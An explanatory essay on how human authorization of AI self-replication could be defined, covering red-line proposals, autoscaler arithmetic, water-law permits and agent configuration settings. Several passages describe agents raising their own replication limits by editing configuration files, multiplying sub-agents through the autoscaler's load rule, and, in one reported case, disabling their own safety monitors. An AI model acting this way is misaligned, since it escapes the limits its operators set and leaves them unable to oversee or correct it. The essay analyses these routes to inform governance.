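# Standing authorizations for AI replication and their limits

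## What is a standing authorization for AI replication?

A standing authorization for AI replication is a permission, given once in advance, that covers later copies of an AI system without a further human decision. Companies that run software routinely put such permissions in cloud service settings, machine configuration files and contracts, mostly with cost and reliability in mind. Scientists and campaigners have proposed banning AI systems from copying themselves unless a human authorizes it. If such a ban took effect now, it would be unclear whether a permission given months earlier satisfied it.

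Suppose a company runs an AI service that answers customers' questions. In March, an engineer configured it to run between 10 and 50 instances (running copies of the system). One night in October, the load rises and the service goes from 12 instances to 32 within an hour, while everyone who could approve the increase is asleep. Who authorized the 20 new instances?

The engineer picked two numbers seven months earlier, knowing nothing about this particular night. Her manager approved a budget, and the cloud provider agreed by contract to supply machines on demand. The customers caused the load but didn't know it had any other effect. The autoscaler, which is software that starts and stops instances by a preset rule as measured load changes, determined when the instances started and how many there were, but an autoscaler can't authorize anything. The authorization presumably came from the engineer,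 who authorized a range without deciding on any of the 20 instances.

### The wording of the two main proposals

The older of the two proposals comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West. According to the hosts' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao attended. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* reports that the resulting statement had 24 signatories and set out five red lines. On replication, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". This covers both "exact copies of itself" and "creating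 new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

The other proposal comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society that began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The campaign's FAQ lists, as one of several example red lines, a ban on developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The signed call itself contains no rule on replication. It asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but doesn't specify which ones.

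The campaign credits this line to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but the wording has changed. The campaign's version drops "assistance", so a human only has to permit the copy, not help make it. It also drops the clause about new systems of similar ability. Both versions forbid systems that *can* copy themselves without permission, whether or not they ever do. A company could therefore have valid authorization for every copy its system has made and still be in breach, if nothing would have stopped the system from making others without permission.

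Neither wording settles whether approval may come in advance. The word "explicit" helps little, since the engineer's setting is explicit about the range but contains nothing about any particular copy. The next section covers the arguments over whether that is enough. The campaign's explanatory pages don't settle the question either. The campaign says it does not focus on endorsing any specific red line, and it leaves definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Its launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, includes the same caveat. In its list of questions, the campaign also paraphrases the Beijing line as a restriction on systems that replicate "without human oversight". This is a third standard, because someone can oversee an autoscaler by glancing at a dashboard every Monday without approving any copies.

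Its organizers know that drafting remains to be done. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the French Center for AI Safety, lists legally precise treaty language among the open projects. An explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, suggests that self-replication may be "more amenable to a clear, technical definition" than power-seeking because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. This seems half right. An inspector with access to the machines can often establish that a new copy exists, but whether a human approved it depends on facts about people, documents and settings. The explainer includes the condition "without human approval" but does not define approval.

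The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by Stuart Russell and other members of one of the Forum's expert councils, distinguishes unacceptable uses of AI by humans from unacceptable behaviours of AI systems, which it defines as things a system must not do even when a human requests them. It lists self-replication among the behaviours, so it is unclear what a human authorization could permit. The piece also refers to "unauthorized" self-replication in one place and says in another that systems must not "autonomously" copy themselves. An agent that copies itself unprompted, under a permission its operator gave last month, is acting autonomously but with authorization. One way to reconcile these passages is to read "authorization" as something more formal than a user's request, perhaps a decision by whoever is responsible for the system. That reading is sensible, but none of the texts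 discussed here contains it.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from its Venice meeting in September 2024, proposed requiring frontier developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as the Beijing ones. A developer subject to that requirement would need to know whether the 20 instances from last night count as crossing one.

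### What counts as a copy

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful outputs. The file does nothing by itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats the model as one component of a system, which consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Someone creates an instance by loading the weights onto chips and connecting the other components.

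A stored copy is anything not running that someone or something could start: the weights, a disk image (a snapshot of a whole machine's software), or an agent's saved state, including the notes and history it would need to resume its work. Any number of instances can be started from one stored copy, and stopping them all does not delete it.

AI agents are systems that use tools to work through a task in many steps. They add one more kind of copy, the sub-agent, which is an AI agent that another AI agent starts to do part of its task. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the developer's claim that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents.

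The number of copies at a given moment depends on who is counting and why. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, wanted to give AI systems something like an aircraft's tail number, so they defined an instance by a context window (the stretch of text the model is working from) and the user who began it, which is roughly one chat session. If a single server process answers 200 people at once, an engineer sees one running copy, but under this definition there are 200 instances. Asking the chatbot to regenerate a response also creates a new instance. Conversely, a single conversation can move between many chips in different parts of the world, as Arbel and colleagues point out.

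Sub-agents make it harder to count agents. Arbel and colleagues open with a story set in 2030, in which a user agrees to let an AI agent improve a slow internet connection and the agent starts seventeen copies of itself. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would count eighteen agents, because it treats every sub-agent as a separate instance with its own identifier and a verifiable link to its parent, even if it runs for only a few seconds. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) would count one, provided the controller and its sub-agents act as one system. Under its rule, copying weights also doesn't raise the count unless it produces another active system that can help add more.

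These rules serve different purposes. The identity framework needs fine distinctions to trace an action to whatever performed it. *Ecology of AI Agents* models how a population of cooperating AI systems grows, so it focuses on new sources of growth. A ban on unauthorized copying needs its own rule, because neither of these suits it. A rule that counts too coarsely would treat a swarm of any size as part of its controller, and would not count a second set of weights on someone else's disk as a replication. A rule that counts too finely, such as by chat session, would treat a user's click on "regenerate" as a replication.

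A number in an authorization means little until someone states what is being counted. "Instance" is deliberately broad here and covers any running copy with its own process, memory or task. The engineer's limit of 50 referred to server processes. If each process can handle 200 conversations, her limit allows 10,000 conversations at a time, whether they come from 10,000 customers or from 100 agents with 99 sub-agents each.

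### Three ways in which a copy can start

People say that a system "scaled up" or "spun up another copy" without saying who or what did it. They use these phrases for three quite different events.

An operator can create a new instance by typing a command or pressing a button. The operator's decision applies to that particular copy, and the operator supplies both the approval and the assistance that the Beijing statement calls for. Nobody seems to object to this.

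An autoscaler can start a new instance, as in the night-time case. The autoscaler is usually not an AI system, and it works the same way for any online service. AI replication, in the strict sense, means that an AI system causes a further instance or stored copy of itself, or of a comparable system, to exist. Here the cause was a scaling rule and high customer demand, so on a plain reading the AI system did not "copy itself". On that reading, the ban does not cover the 20 instances, and the company does not need to ask who authorized them.

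An AI agent can also start replication. Some products give an agent a tool for starting sub-agents, which it uses when a task looks large enough to split. An agent might also hold credentials, the tokens or keys that let it use a service, and use them to rent a machine, load a set of weights and run it. Both are AI replication when the new system is a copy or a comparable one, though red lines are presumably aimed more at the rented machine than at the tool. The Beijing wording covers only new systems of "similar or greater" ability, so it leaves out weaker helpers. In the story about the slow connection, a cluster of small, cheap agents does some of the probing, and the wording might well not cover them.

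The user in that story tapped "Yes" to a question about his internet connection. This was explicit human approval, but it had nothing to do with copies. If an authorization for the seventeen copies exists, it must come from somewhere else, such as the product's settings or the terms on which the company offers it. Good record-keeping does not provide authorization either. Chan and colleagues would link each "descendant" instance to its "ancestor", and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar proposal for cases where an agent splits a harmful task among sub-agents. Such links help an investigator find out which agent started which, but they do not show that anyone permitted it.

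An agent can cause the autoscaler to start more instances. If an agent starts 99 sub-agents, they generate load, and the autoscaler responds with more server processes. An agent with permission to edit configuration files could also change the autoscaler's setting from 50 to 500. In both cases, the autoscaler follows the same simple rule as before, but an AI system has caused the new instances to exist. So the company still has to worry about the autoscaler if its agents can add to the load on the service that runs them or change that service's settings.

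One commenter under the campaign's launch post complained that the ban was too broad and might cover harmless existing systems such as evolutionary algorithms, programs that copy and vary candidate solutions. Another replied that copying inside such a program is limited and contained, unlike releasing a smart virus that spreads through the internet. The reply is reasonable, but as worded, the proposed rule depends on authorization rather than containment, so a contained system that copies itself without authorization would still break it.

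Some would take away an AI's means of replicating rather than regulate permission to replicate. At a closed session in London in December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible red lines, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that they found attempts at autonomous self-replication an unacceptable risk. One of the corresponding red lines would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them and bar them from large cloud computing services. This would block the agent with the rented machine, but not the autoscaler or any sub-agents that the operator's own software starts at an agent's request. None of the corresponding red lines addresses who may approve a copy.

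### Approval for each copy, or once in advance

The alternative to a standing authorization is per-copy approval, in which a human makes a separate decision before each copy is created. In the night-time case, the company would have to wake someone up and ask 20 times. More likely, it would ask once for approval to add all 20 instances. Strictly, that approval is already a very small standing authorization, because one decision covers several copies, all of which will exist a few minutes later. The engineer's setting in March differs in how much it covers, how long it lasts, and how much she could have known about the circumstances.

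A standing authorization can have limits, and it gives no permission outside them. There are four obvious kinds. A limit on number restricts how many copies may exist. A limit on duration sets a time when the permission expires. A limit on location restricts where copies may run or be stored, such as on particular machines, in a company's own account or within a country. A limit on purpose ties the permission to a task.

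The engineer's setting specifies only a limit of fifty server processes, with no end date. The service runs in one data centre because the company set it up there, and it answers customers' questions because everyone assumes that is its purpose, but the setting requires neither. A fifty-first process would not be permitted tonight, while a fiftieth would still be permitted three years from now, even after the engineer had left the company and the service had moved on to other work.

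## Can approval given in advance count as explicit human approval?

A year after IDAIS drew its red line, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that, as the line applies to self-improvement, the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". Their paper came out of a two-day workshop where 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking agreed on four recommendations for AI developers. None of the four supplies the criteria. One calls for tools to detect internal agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorized training runs. To use such a tool, a developer must already know which runs were authorized.

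### Three readings and three cases

A ban on copying without explicit human approval can be read in at least three ways. On the strict reading, a human must approve each copy. On the loose reading, any prior human permission counts, however broad. On the middle reading, prior permission counts only if it has stated limits, and only for copies that stay within them.

Three cases show how much these readings differ. The first is the engineer's web service, which may grow from 10 to 50 instances. This case assumes that the company's own agents cause some of the load, because otherwise the ban wouldn't apply. The second is a coding agent whose operator lets it start up to eight copies of itself as helpers per task, but doesn't let the helpers start their own. The third is an agent whose operator has added one line to its instructions, allowing it to copy itself whenever that seems useful.

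| Case | Strict reading | Loose reading | Middle reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web service, 10 to 50 instances | Breach, unless someone approves each new instance | Complies | Complies up to 50 |
| Agent with up to eight helpers per task | Breach, unless someone approves each helper | Complies | Complies up to eight; a helper's own helper is a breach |
| Agent told to copy itself whenever useful | Breach from the first copy nobody approved | Complies, however many copies it makes | Breach, because the permission has no limits |

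The strict and loose readings each treat all three cases alike. On the strict reading, a company whose web service grows overnight crosses the red line just as much as a company that has told an agent to copy itself at will, yet presumably few supporters of a red line on replication worry about the web service. On the loose reading, neither company crosses it. Only the middle reading separates the cases, and it does so roughly where most people would. That is a good reason for drafters to adopt it, but it isn't evidence that the scientists in Beijing had it in mind.

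The word "explicit" doesn't distinguish the three cases either, because someone wrote down the permission in each. If anything, the instruction to copy whenever useful is the most explicit.

The Beijing line also requires human "assistance", which suggests that a person does part of the work of making the copy. Someone who typed a number into a settings file in March has done little to assist with an instance that starts in October. If the word matters at all, it supports the strict reading, although the later campaign dropped the word.

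The middle reading also has a weakness, because a permission can state limits that barely restrict anything. One for ten million copies until 2090 has both a number and a date. For the limits to be meaningful, they must be narrow enough that the person approving them has some idea of what she is approving. The system must also be unable to exceed them. Both red lines cover what a system is *able* to do, so the coding agent's operator is already in breach if the agent could start a ninth helper, even if it hasn't.

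### The practical case for deciding in advance

Suppose a company's systems create 10,000 copies a day, and a human spends 30 seconds reviewing each request. The reviews would take about 83 hours a day. The company would need eleven people working eight-hour shifts, with no other duties and almost no breaks.

A large company can afford eleven people, so cost alone doesn't rule out the strict reading. Delay is a bigger problem. If an agent asks for 100 helpers at once, the swarm size Kimi K2.5's developer claims, one reviewer needs 50 minutes to review the requests. Some sub-agents run for only a few seconds, so the wait for approval would be much longer than the run itself.

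Request number 6,412 looks much like request number 6,411, so a reviewer may learn little by looking at it for 30 seconds. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), citing a report on the failures of multi-agent systems, lists three ways in which a high volume of requests weakens human scrutiny: people trust the machine too readily, tire of deciding, and stop paying attention. Tired reviewers can eventually start approving requests by reflex. Such approval would be explicit and human but close to worthless, and the engineer may well have put more thought into her one number than the eleven reviewers would put into a day's requests.

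The obvious fix is to approve copies in batches, but anyone who accepts this has given up the strict reading that each copy needs its own approval. The remaining disagreement is over how many copies one approval can cover.

Blycha and colleagues offer the fullest argument for advance approval, under the heading "judgment written in advance". They start from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who remarked in 1960 that when a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that its user can't step in before it has finished, the user had better be sure beforehand of the purpose put into it. The user of an AI agent that trades with many parties within milliseconds is in that position, so she has to exercise her judgment when she drafts the rules.

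In one design, a named person who answers for an AI agent writes machine-readable clauses that govern what the agent may do. Software called a legal interlock checks each act against the clauses before the agent performs it. The interlock can allow the act, deny it, forward it to another system for a decision, or escalate it to the person, who has to consider only the escalated cases.

Supporters of standing authorizations compare a person who approves AI replication in advance to an investor who sets in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. Nobody consults the investor again when a trade happens, and she can't disown it afterwards. Supporters add that the law has long let one employer control a large workforce in much the same way, by delegating authority of defined scope.

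The share order comparison shows that the investor is responsible for the trade, but people can be responsible for things they didn't approve, as employers often are for their employees' conduct. The order also looks like approval because the investor fixed the stock, the price and the amount, which is everything she cares about. If she had told her broker to buy whatever seemed useful, she might still have to pay for the shares, but it would be odd to say that she had approved each purchase. So the comparison supports the middle reading and gives the loose one very little support.

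Blycha and colleagues are not proposing anything loose. Under their replication policy, the responsible person decides all of the following before the first copy exists:

- whether the agent may replicate at all, and for what purpose
- how many copies it may make, and to what depth, meaning whether copies may make copies, and how many generations of them
- on which models, platforms and hosts each copy may run
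- how long each copy's credential is valid
- what each copy may do and spend
- whether a copy needs a further approval, from one party or from several

The interlock would check every proposed copy against this policy, and a registry would list each new copy under the agent that made it. As with the arithmetic above, Blycha and colleagues' reason is practical: agents replicate at machine speed, which leaves no time for a person to decide on each copy.

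Each new copy can escalate questions, so a growing group of copies could overwhelm the one person who is supposed to answer. The policy therefore caps the rate of questions for the whole group. If the group exceeds the cap, the interlock narrows what the copies may do or suspends further copying until the person has caught up. An agent may never approve a request from a copy that it created.

One anticipated addition is a model trained on the person's past decisions, which could refuse or narrow an act on her behalf but never widen a permission. If she keeps approving the same kind of request, the model may propose a new clause. Once she approves it, the interlock allows such acts without further approval. In practice, per-copy approval would turn into standing authorization this way, as people get tired of approving each request.

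The common law offers some support for consent given in advance. An agent (a person who acts for someone else, the principal) may not delegate that authority to another agent without the principal's express or implied consent. Blycha and colleagues concede that this rule doesn't govern AI agents, which are not agents in the legal sense. But they argue that its rationale may apply even more strongly to AI agents, because one can create more sub-agents than any principal could review. Under their design, the principal consents in a written instrument before any sub-agent exists, and the same instrument provides a way to revoke that consent.

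Nobody has yet published a test of this proposal. Blycha and colleagues report that a simulation is running at a supercomputing facility but has not yet produced quantitative results. They describe their statements about which failures the architecture would prevent as design claims that still need a formal specification. They also accept that the scheme can't stop someone from copying an openly available model onto hardware outside it. At most, it can limit what such a copy can do, because registered parties would refuse to deal with the copy.

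The authors may also have a commercial interest in their proposal. They mention a provisional patent application, filed in Australia with a counterpart in the United States, and they urge governments to make registration of AI agents a condition of doing business. If the patent covers the architecture, its holders stand to gain from that advice. The authors also expect lawyers to gain a new market in drafting the instruments. But they want the protocols to be open so that anyone can build a compatible registry. The argument about advance judgment doesn't depend on their product, and a commercial interest wouldn't make it wrong. It is still a reason to wait for simulation results, preferably independent ones, before believing that the interlock works.

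### What the author of the rule did not foresee

Rules written in advance omit whatever their writers didn't foresee. Blycha and colleagues take this objection seriously and draw it mainly from the legal scholar Noam Kolt. By their account, Kolt starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that if an AI system's objective omits something its designer cares about, the system will often push that variable to an extreme. Kolt infers that highly capable agents will tend to achieve easily measured goals at the expense of others. His example is an agent that runs an online business at a profit by ethically dubious means.

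Blycha and colleagues then apply the example to their own design. If the clauses cap the value of each transaction and list the parties with whom the agent may deal, a pricing practice that misleads customers can satisfy both. They say that their interlock does not constrain anything the clauses omit. Kolt also thinks the problem grows as people deploy agents with little oversight in situations the designers never contemplated. He draws on Roberto Tallarita's point that investors cannot write rules for every situation.

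A system can change after a human approves copying it, so new copies may meet the permission's limits and still differ from what the human approved. Suppose that in March someone permits a system to run up to 50 instances, in the company's own account, until the end of December, to answer customers' questions. At that point the system can look up an order and apologize for the delay. In August another team gives it the power to issue refunds and change delivery addresses. Every instance that starts in October is within all four limits, but no human has approved 50 copies of a system that can issue refunds, because the approver had the March version in mind.

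Tying the permission to a version of the system can fix this, but somebody still has to think of the next omission. Blycha and colleagues offer several partial answers. The clauses can include a standard in ordinary language, such as a ban on misleading customers, and name a human or a model to judge proposed acts against it. Software can watch for departures from an agent's normal pattern, such as unexpected replication. Lawyers can review the clauses from time to time. These measures should catch cases that somebody partly foresaw. Using a model as the judge adds a difficulty, because models tend to favour their own outputs and can collude. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a different model as the judge.

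The objection supports per-copy approval less than it seems to. A reviewer who looks at a request in October has October's facts and might ask about the refunds, but she probably won't if she has 30 seconds for it and several thousand more requests to review. By Blycha and colleagues' account, Kolt himself expects highly capable agents to be costly to monitor at superhuman speed and scale, and concludes that human oversight is not an adequate solution on its own.

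Per-copy approval also has a weakness that a good advance permission avoids. A reviewer who considers 10,000 requests one at a time, each for one harmless copy, never has to decide whether there should be 10,000 copies, but someone who sets a ceiling does. The objection does support keeping permissions short-lived and narrow, so that a human looks again before too much has changed.

The loose reading faces a more basic objection. If an operator can give approval by telling a system to copy itself whenever useful, then every copy that system makes is approved, and the ban forbids none of them. Any developer could comply with the treaty by adding a sentence to the instructions of each of its products. A defender could reply that the ban would still cover systems that nobody gave permission to, such as a stolen model that someone's agent sets running on rented machines. But the thief could add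 the same sentence. Restricting who may give permission could solve this problem, but advance approval would then no longer be unlimited.

### A precedent from American water law

Regulators faced a version of this problem decades ago with projects such as culverts, boat ramps and driveways. Under section 404 of the US Clean Water Act, anyone who wants to put dredged or fill material into federally protected waters needs authorization from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. According to the Corps' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026), a standard individual permit took an average of 253 days in fiscal year 2024, and the Corps estimates an applicant's costs at $21,157 to $42,314 for a project that affects up to three acres of wetland.

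For minor work, section 404(e) lets the Corps approve a whole category of activities at once by issuing a general permit, after public notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Anyone whose project fits the category and meets the conditions may rely on the permit. The Corps has issued such permits nationwide since 1977. The 57 now in force run from March 15, 2026 to March 15, 2031. *Army Corps Reissues and Modifies Nationwide Permits Adding One New Permit* (2026), by the law firm Sive, Paget & Riesel, gives the same starting date.

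How much attention officials give a project varies with its size. The Corps expects people to carry out about 31,700 activities a year under these permits without having to notify it, so no official has to look at roughly three in five projects. For another 21,700 or so, the builder must send a notification first, and in 2024 these took 55 days on average. In most cases, the builder may go ahead if the Corps hasn't answered a complete notification within 45 days. But the builder must wait for a written answer if the project might affect an endangered species or if the builder wants to exceed one of the permit's limits. Treating silence as approval would be hard to reconcile with a ban that requires *explicit* approval.

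What keeps this from being the loose reading? Several things, and most have a plausible counterpart for copies.

The activities in a category must be similar in nature, which limits the purposes a permit can be used for. Permit 14, for example, covers water crossings for roads, railways, trails, driveways and runways, but a builder can't use it for a car park or train station.

The permitted activities must have minimal effects, both individually and together. Before issuing a permit, the Corps estimates how often people will use it and how many acres they will affect. District staff then monitor its use, and if the total effect in a watershed is close to being more than minimal, they can recommend suspending the permit there. This makes someone responsible for the total effect, which a person reviewing single requests never sees.

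Many of the permits limit how many acres of water may be lost. Under permit 14, a crossing may cause the loss of at most half an acre of non-tidal waters or a third of an acre of tidal waters. The builder must notify the Corps beforehand if the loss will exceed a tenth of an acre. An official may waive a limit only if the permit provides for waivers, and only in writing.

Regional officials may add their own conditions to a permit, but only to restrict it further. In *Announcing Reissuance of the Nationwide Permits (NWPs)* (2026), the Corps's San Francisco district expected its regional conditions to help protect high-value waters in its part of California. Blycha and colleagues similarly let a trained model narrow a permission but never widen it. Both arrangements are sensible because a mistake by the regional officials or the model causes inconvenience but doesn't create a permission that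 nobody senior gave.

No permit may last more than five years. The Corps then has to propose it again and take comments, and renewal is not a formality. In the latest round it heard from more than 450 states, tribes, organizations and individuals, and it let one of the existing 57 permits, for fish farming, lapse. (Builders with work already under way when a permit expires get a grace period.)

Anyone may combine two different permits on one project, but may not use the same permit twice. The project must stay within the ceiling of each permit, and the total loss may not exceed the higher of the two. For example, permit 39 covers commercial buildings, and its list of examples has included AI data centres since this year. Its ceiling is half an acre. Permit 46, for filling certain ditches, has a ceiling of one acre. A company that needs both for one data centre may fill one acre in total,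 with no more than half an acre of that for the building.

These limits depend on what counts as one project. Each separate and distant place where a road or pipeline crosses water counts as its own project. The builder of a highway that crosses forty streams at such places can therefore use permit 14 forty times and fill up to 20 acres, provided the Corps still considers the combined effects minimal. Similarly, an AI agent allowed eight helpers per task could get 320 by splitting one task into forty.

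Some critics dispute that the Corps checks enough before it issues the permits. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported in January that opponents had gone to court over both the 2017 and the 2021 versions of the permit for oil and gas pipelines, that the case about the 2021 version was still pending, and that environmental groups might also challenge the 2026 version. Those groups maintain that the Corps should have consulted the federal wildlife agencies before issuing the permits. When approval is given in advance, the dispute shifts to how carefully the permission was examined when it was issued, because it may not be examined again.

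Section 10 of the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899, an older statute, is closer to the wording of the AI red lines. It bars anyone from building in navigable waters unless the Secretary of the Army has authorized the work before it begins. Unlike section 404(e), it doesn't mention general permits, but the Corps considers the word "authorized" broad enough to cover them and has issued them on that basis since 1975. An agency's view of its own powers doesn't settle what the word must mean, but this one shows how officials who have to administer a bare requirement of authorization can turn it into advance approval of whole categories. The campaign's phrase "explicit human authorization" could easily be read the same way. Drafters who want per-copy approval will have to write it down, and if they want advance approval with limits, section 404(e) is a better model than section 10.

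The comparison with permit 14 fails in one large respect, because an AI agent with permission to copy itself can create more users of that permission. Use of permit 14 depends on how many people want to cross a stream, and each of them has to find the money, concrete and time. The Corps can estimate the total from almost fifty years of experience. If an agent may start eight helpers and each helper inherits the same allowance, there can be 8 helpers in the first generation, 64 in the second and 512 in the third, without any agent exceeding its limit of eight.

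Wetland fill and AI copies also differ in smaller ways. Fill stays where the builder put it, while anyone with access to a stored copy of an agent can move it to another country in an afternoon. AI also changes much more in five years than a wetland does. And the Corps can say with some confidence how half an acre of fill affects a stream, but nobody has a comparable figure for the effects of one more copy of a capable agent, so "minimal effects" would be much harder to establish.

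These differences don't rule out advance approval, but they change what it must contain. A permission to replicate must state whether the copies inherit it, and its ceiling must apply to all the copies combined. Blycha and colleagues' policy covers both points, with a limit on depth and ceilings for the group. The nationwide permits have no limit on depth because regulating culverts never required one.

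## How do autoscaling rules and agent settings authorize new copies?

The engineer who allowed between 10 and 50 instances typed those numbers into an autoscaler's settings. Kubernetes, free software for running programs across many machines, includes a widely used autoscaler and calls the running copies of a program replicas. Its *HorizontalPodAutoscaler Walkthrough* includes a sample settings file for a small web server, with a minimum of 1 replica, a maximum of 10 and a target of 50% average processor use. Anyone searching a company's files for proof that a human authorized replication would find the word "replicas" next to a number, but would find it harder to tell whether the person who typed the number was deciding anything about AI.

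### The autoscaling loop

According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the autoscaler works in rounds, by default one every 15 seconds. In each round, it does the following:

1. It measures how busy each instance is, for example by its processor use, and takes the average.
2. It divides the average by the target. If the result is within 10% of 1, it does nothing until the next round.
3. Otherwise, it multiplies the current number of instances by the result and rounds up.
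4. If the new number is below the minimum or above the maximum, it uses the minimum or maximum instead.
5. It passes the number on to other parts of Kubernetes, which start or stop instances to match.

The third step is a one-line formula, in which "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number:

desired = ceil(current × measured / target)

Suppose the engineer's service has a target load of 60%, and its 10 instances are 90% busy. The formula gives 10 × 90 / 60 = 15, so five new instances start. The same work now keeps 15 instances 60% busy, so in the next round the measured load equals the target and the autoscaler does nothing.

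Several of the default rules favour too many instances over too few. When the load rises, the autoscaler can double the number of instances or add four, whichever is more, every 15 seconds. When the load falls, it uses the highest number it has computed in the past five minutes. If the engineer specifies several measures, such as processor use and memory, the autoscaler uses the one that gives the highest number of instances. If it can't read one of them, it may still add instances based on the others, but it won't remove any. This makes sense for a website, where an extra instance costs a little money and a missing one keeps customers waiting. Someone designing an autoscaler with AI replication in mind would probably want defaults that favour too few instances.

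### When agents produce their own load

The loop stabilizes only if new instances reduce the load on the old ones. They do when the load comes from customers, because adding instances doesn't make customers ask more questions. They may not when the load comes from agents that run on the same service. Suppose an agent with a large task starts another sub-agent whenever the service has spare capacity. More instances then lead to more sub-agents, and every instance stays 90% busy however many there are.

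| Round | Instances | Average load | Result of the formula | New number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 90% | 22.5, rounded up to 23 | 23 |
| 3 | 23 | 90% | 34.5, rounded up to 35 | 35 |
| 4 | 35 | 90% | 52.5, rounded up to 53 | 50 (the maximum) |
| 5 | 50 | 90% | 75 | 50 (the maximum) |

Without a maximum, the number would pass 10,000 in the 17th round.

How long this takes depends mainly on how fast instances start. When the autoscaler scales based on processor use, it counts an instance that isn't ready yet as 0% busy. With 10 instances at 90% and five still starting, the average is 60%, so the autoscaler adds no more until the five are ready. If instances are ready within seconds, the service could go from 10 to 50 in about a minute. Instances that have to load a large model first will take longer.

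Most real services that run agents presumably have both kinds of load. Suppose that, of the 90% average load on the 10 instances, customers account for 60 points and the company's own agents for 30. The customers' load on each instance falls as more instances start, but the agents add 30 points to every instance. With 15 instances, the average is 40 + 30 = 70%, and the formula gives 18. With 18, the average is about 63%, which is close enough to the 60% target for the autoscaler to stop. Without the agents, the average would have been 60% and 10 instances would have been enough, so the agents have added eight. That costs some money but is otherwise harmless, because the growth stops. But if the agents alone keep every instance more than 66% busy (the target plus the 10% tolerance), no number of instances can bring the average close enough to the target.

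When ordinary customers produce the load, the engineer can set a generous maximum as insurance against a very busy day, since the service will nearly always meet demand and stop growing much earlier. She may have given the maximum less thought than any other number in the file. Once the agents produce the load, the target and the measurements no longer limit growth, so the maximum alone determines how many copies are authorized. The service grows to 50 instances and stays there because the load never falls.

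Cloud providers usually set a quota, separate from the file, on how much a customer account can rent at once, though the customer can usually ask for a higher one. The quota covers everything the company runs in the account, so a large company's quota may leave room for many times 50 instances. Quotas protect the provider's supply of machines and the customer's budget, which have little to do with how many copies of an AI agent there should be.

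The engineer could also limit how fast the number of instances grows. Kubernetes lets her set how many may start in a period of up to half an hour. If she permits one every half hour, going from 10 to 50 takes 20 hours. Someone would probably notice in that time, but the service also couldn't respond quickly to a sudden rise in customer traffic. A company could avoid this trade-off by running its agents' work on a separate service with a slow autoscaler and a low maximum.

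### Who can edit the file

The minimum and maximum are usually set in a text file, kept with other files that describe the company's machines and networks. In a well-run company, one engineer writes a change to such a file, a colleague reviews it, and someone with permission merges it into the official version. Software then applies that version to the machines. The file's history shows who wrote, reviewed and merged each change, so it is the best evidence of who authorized the 20 instances that started overnight. In a small company, one person may do all of this, or may change the live setting directly and leave less of a record.

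Coding agents can write these changes too. An agent told to speed up a slow website might reasonably conclude that 50 instances are too few and change the maximum to 500. If a human has to merge the change, she authorizes the new maximum, provided she notices it. She could miss it, because it is one added zero in what may be a long list of edits.

A maximum number of instances does little to limit agents that can raise it without human approval. If an agent changes its maximum from 50 to 500 and merges the change itself, it has expanded its own permission. The same is true if software merges the change automatically once it passes tests, because such tests usually check whether the program works, and it works with 500 instances.

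Agent settings have the same problem. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, once had a limit fixed in its code on how many layers of sub-agents could form. OpenAI's code change *Add configurable agent spawn depth (#12251)* replaced it with a value from the user's configuration. Raising the limit had previously required a new version of Codex, but after the change anyone who could edit a configuration file, possibly including an agent, could raise it.

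OpenAI treats some settings as too sensitive for files in a project's folder to control. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex ignores entries there that choose the model provider or control notifications and telemetry (the record of activity that software sends out). Users have to put these in their own configuration, outside the project. But OpenAI's examples put the limit on the number of sub-agents in the project's file, where the agent could change it while working in that folder. Codex also protects some paths inside folders that agents may otherwise change, which would prevent this if those paths include the file. It would be simpler to require users to set the limit in their own configuration, as they do for telemetry.

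Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit its own configuration as part of normal use. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* advises users who want a new type of sub-agent to ask Claude to write the file that defines it. The file lists the tools the sub-agent may use, which can include a tool for starting further sub-agents. Claude Code usually detects a new or changed file within a few seconds and uses it the next time it delegates work. Anthropic's walkthrough includes a step where the user opens and checks the file before trying it out, but users can skip that step.

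Anthropic doesn't let a message from one agent to another count as the user's approval or change the recipient's permissions or configuration. Without this rule, two agents could approve each other's requests. Administrators can supply sub-agent definitions for a whole organization, and these override any definition of the same name in a project.

Configuration can also determine whether anyone watches a new instance. OpenAI reported in October 2026 several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

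### Default limits in agent products

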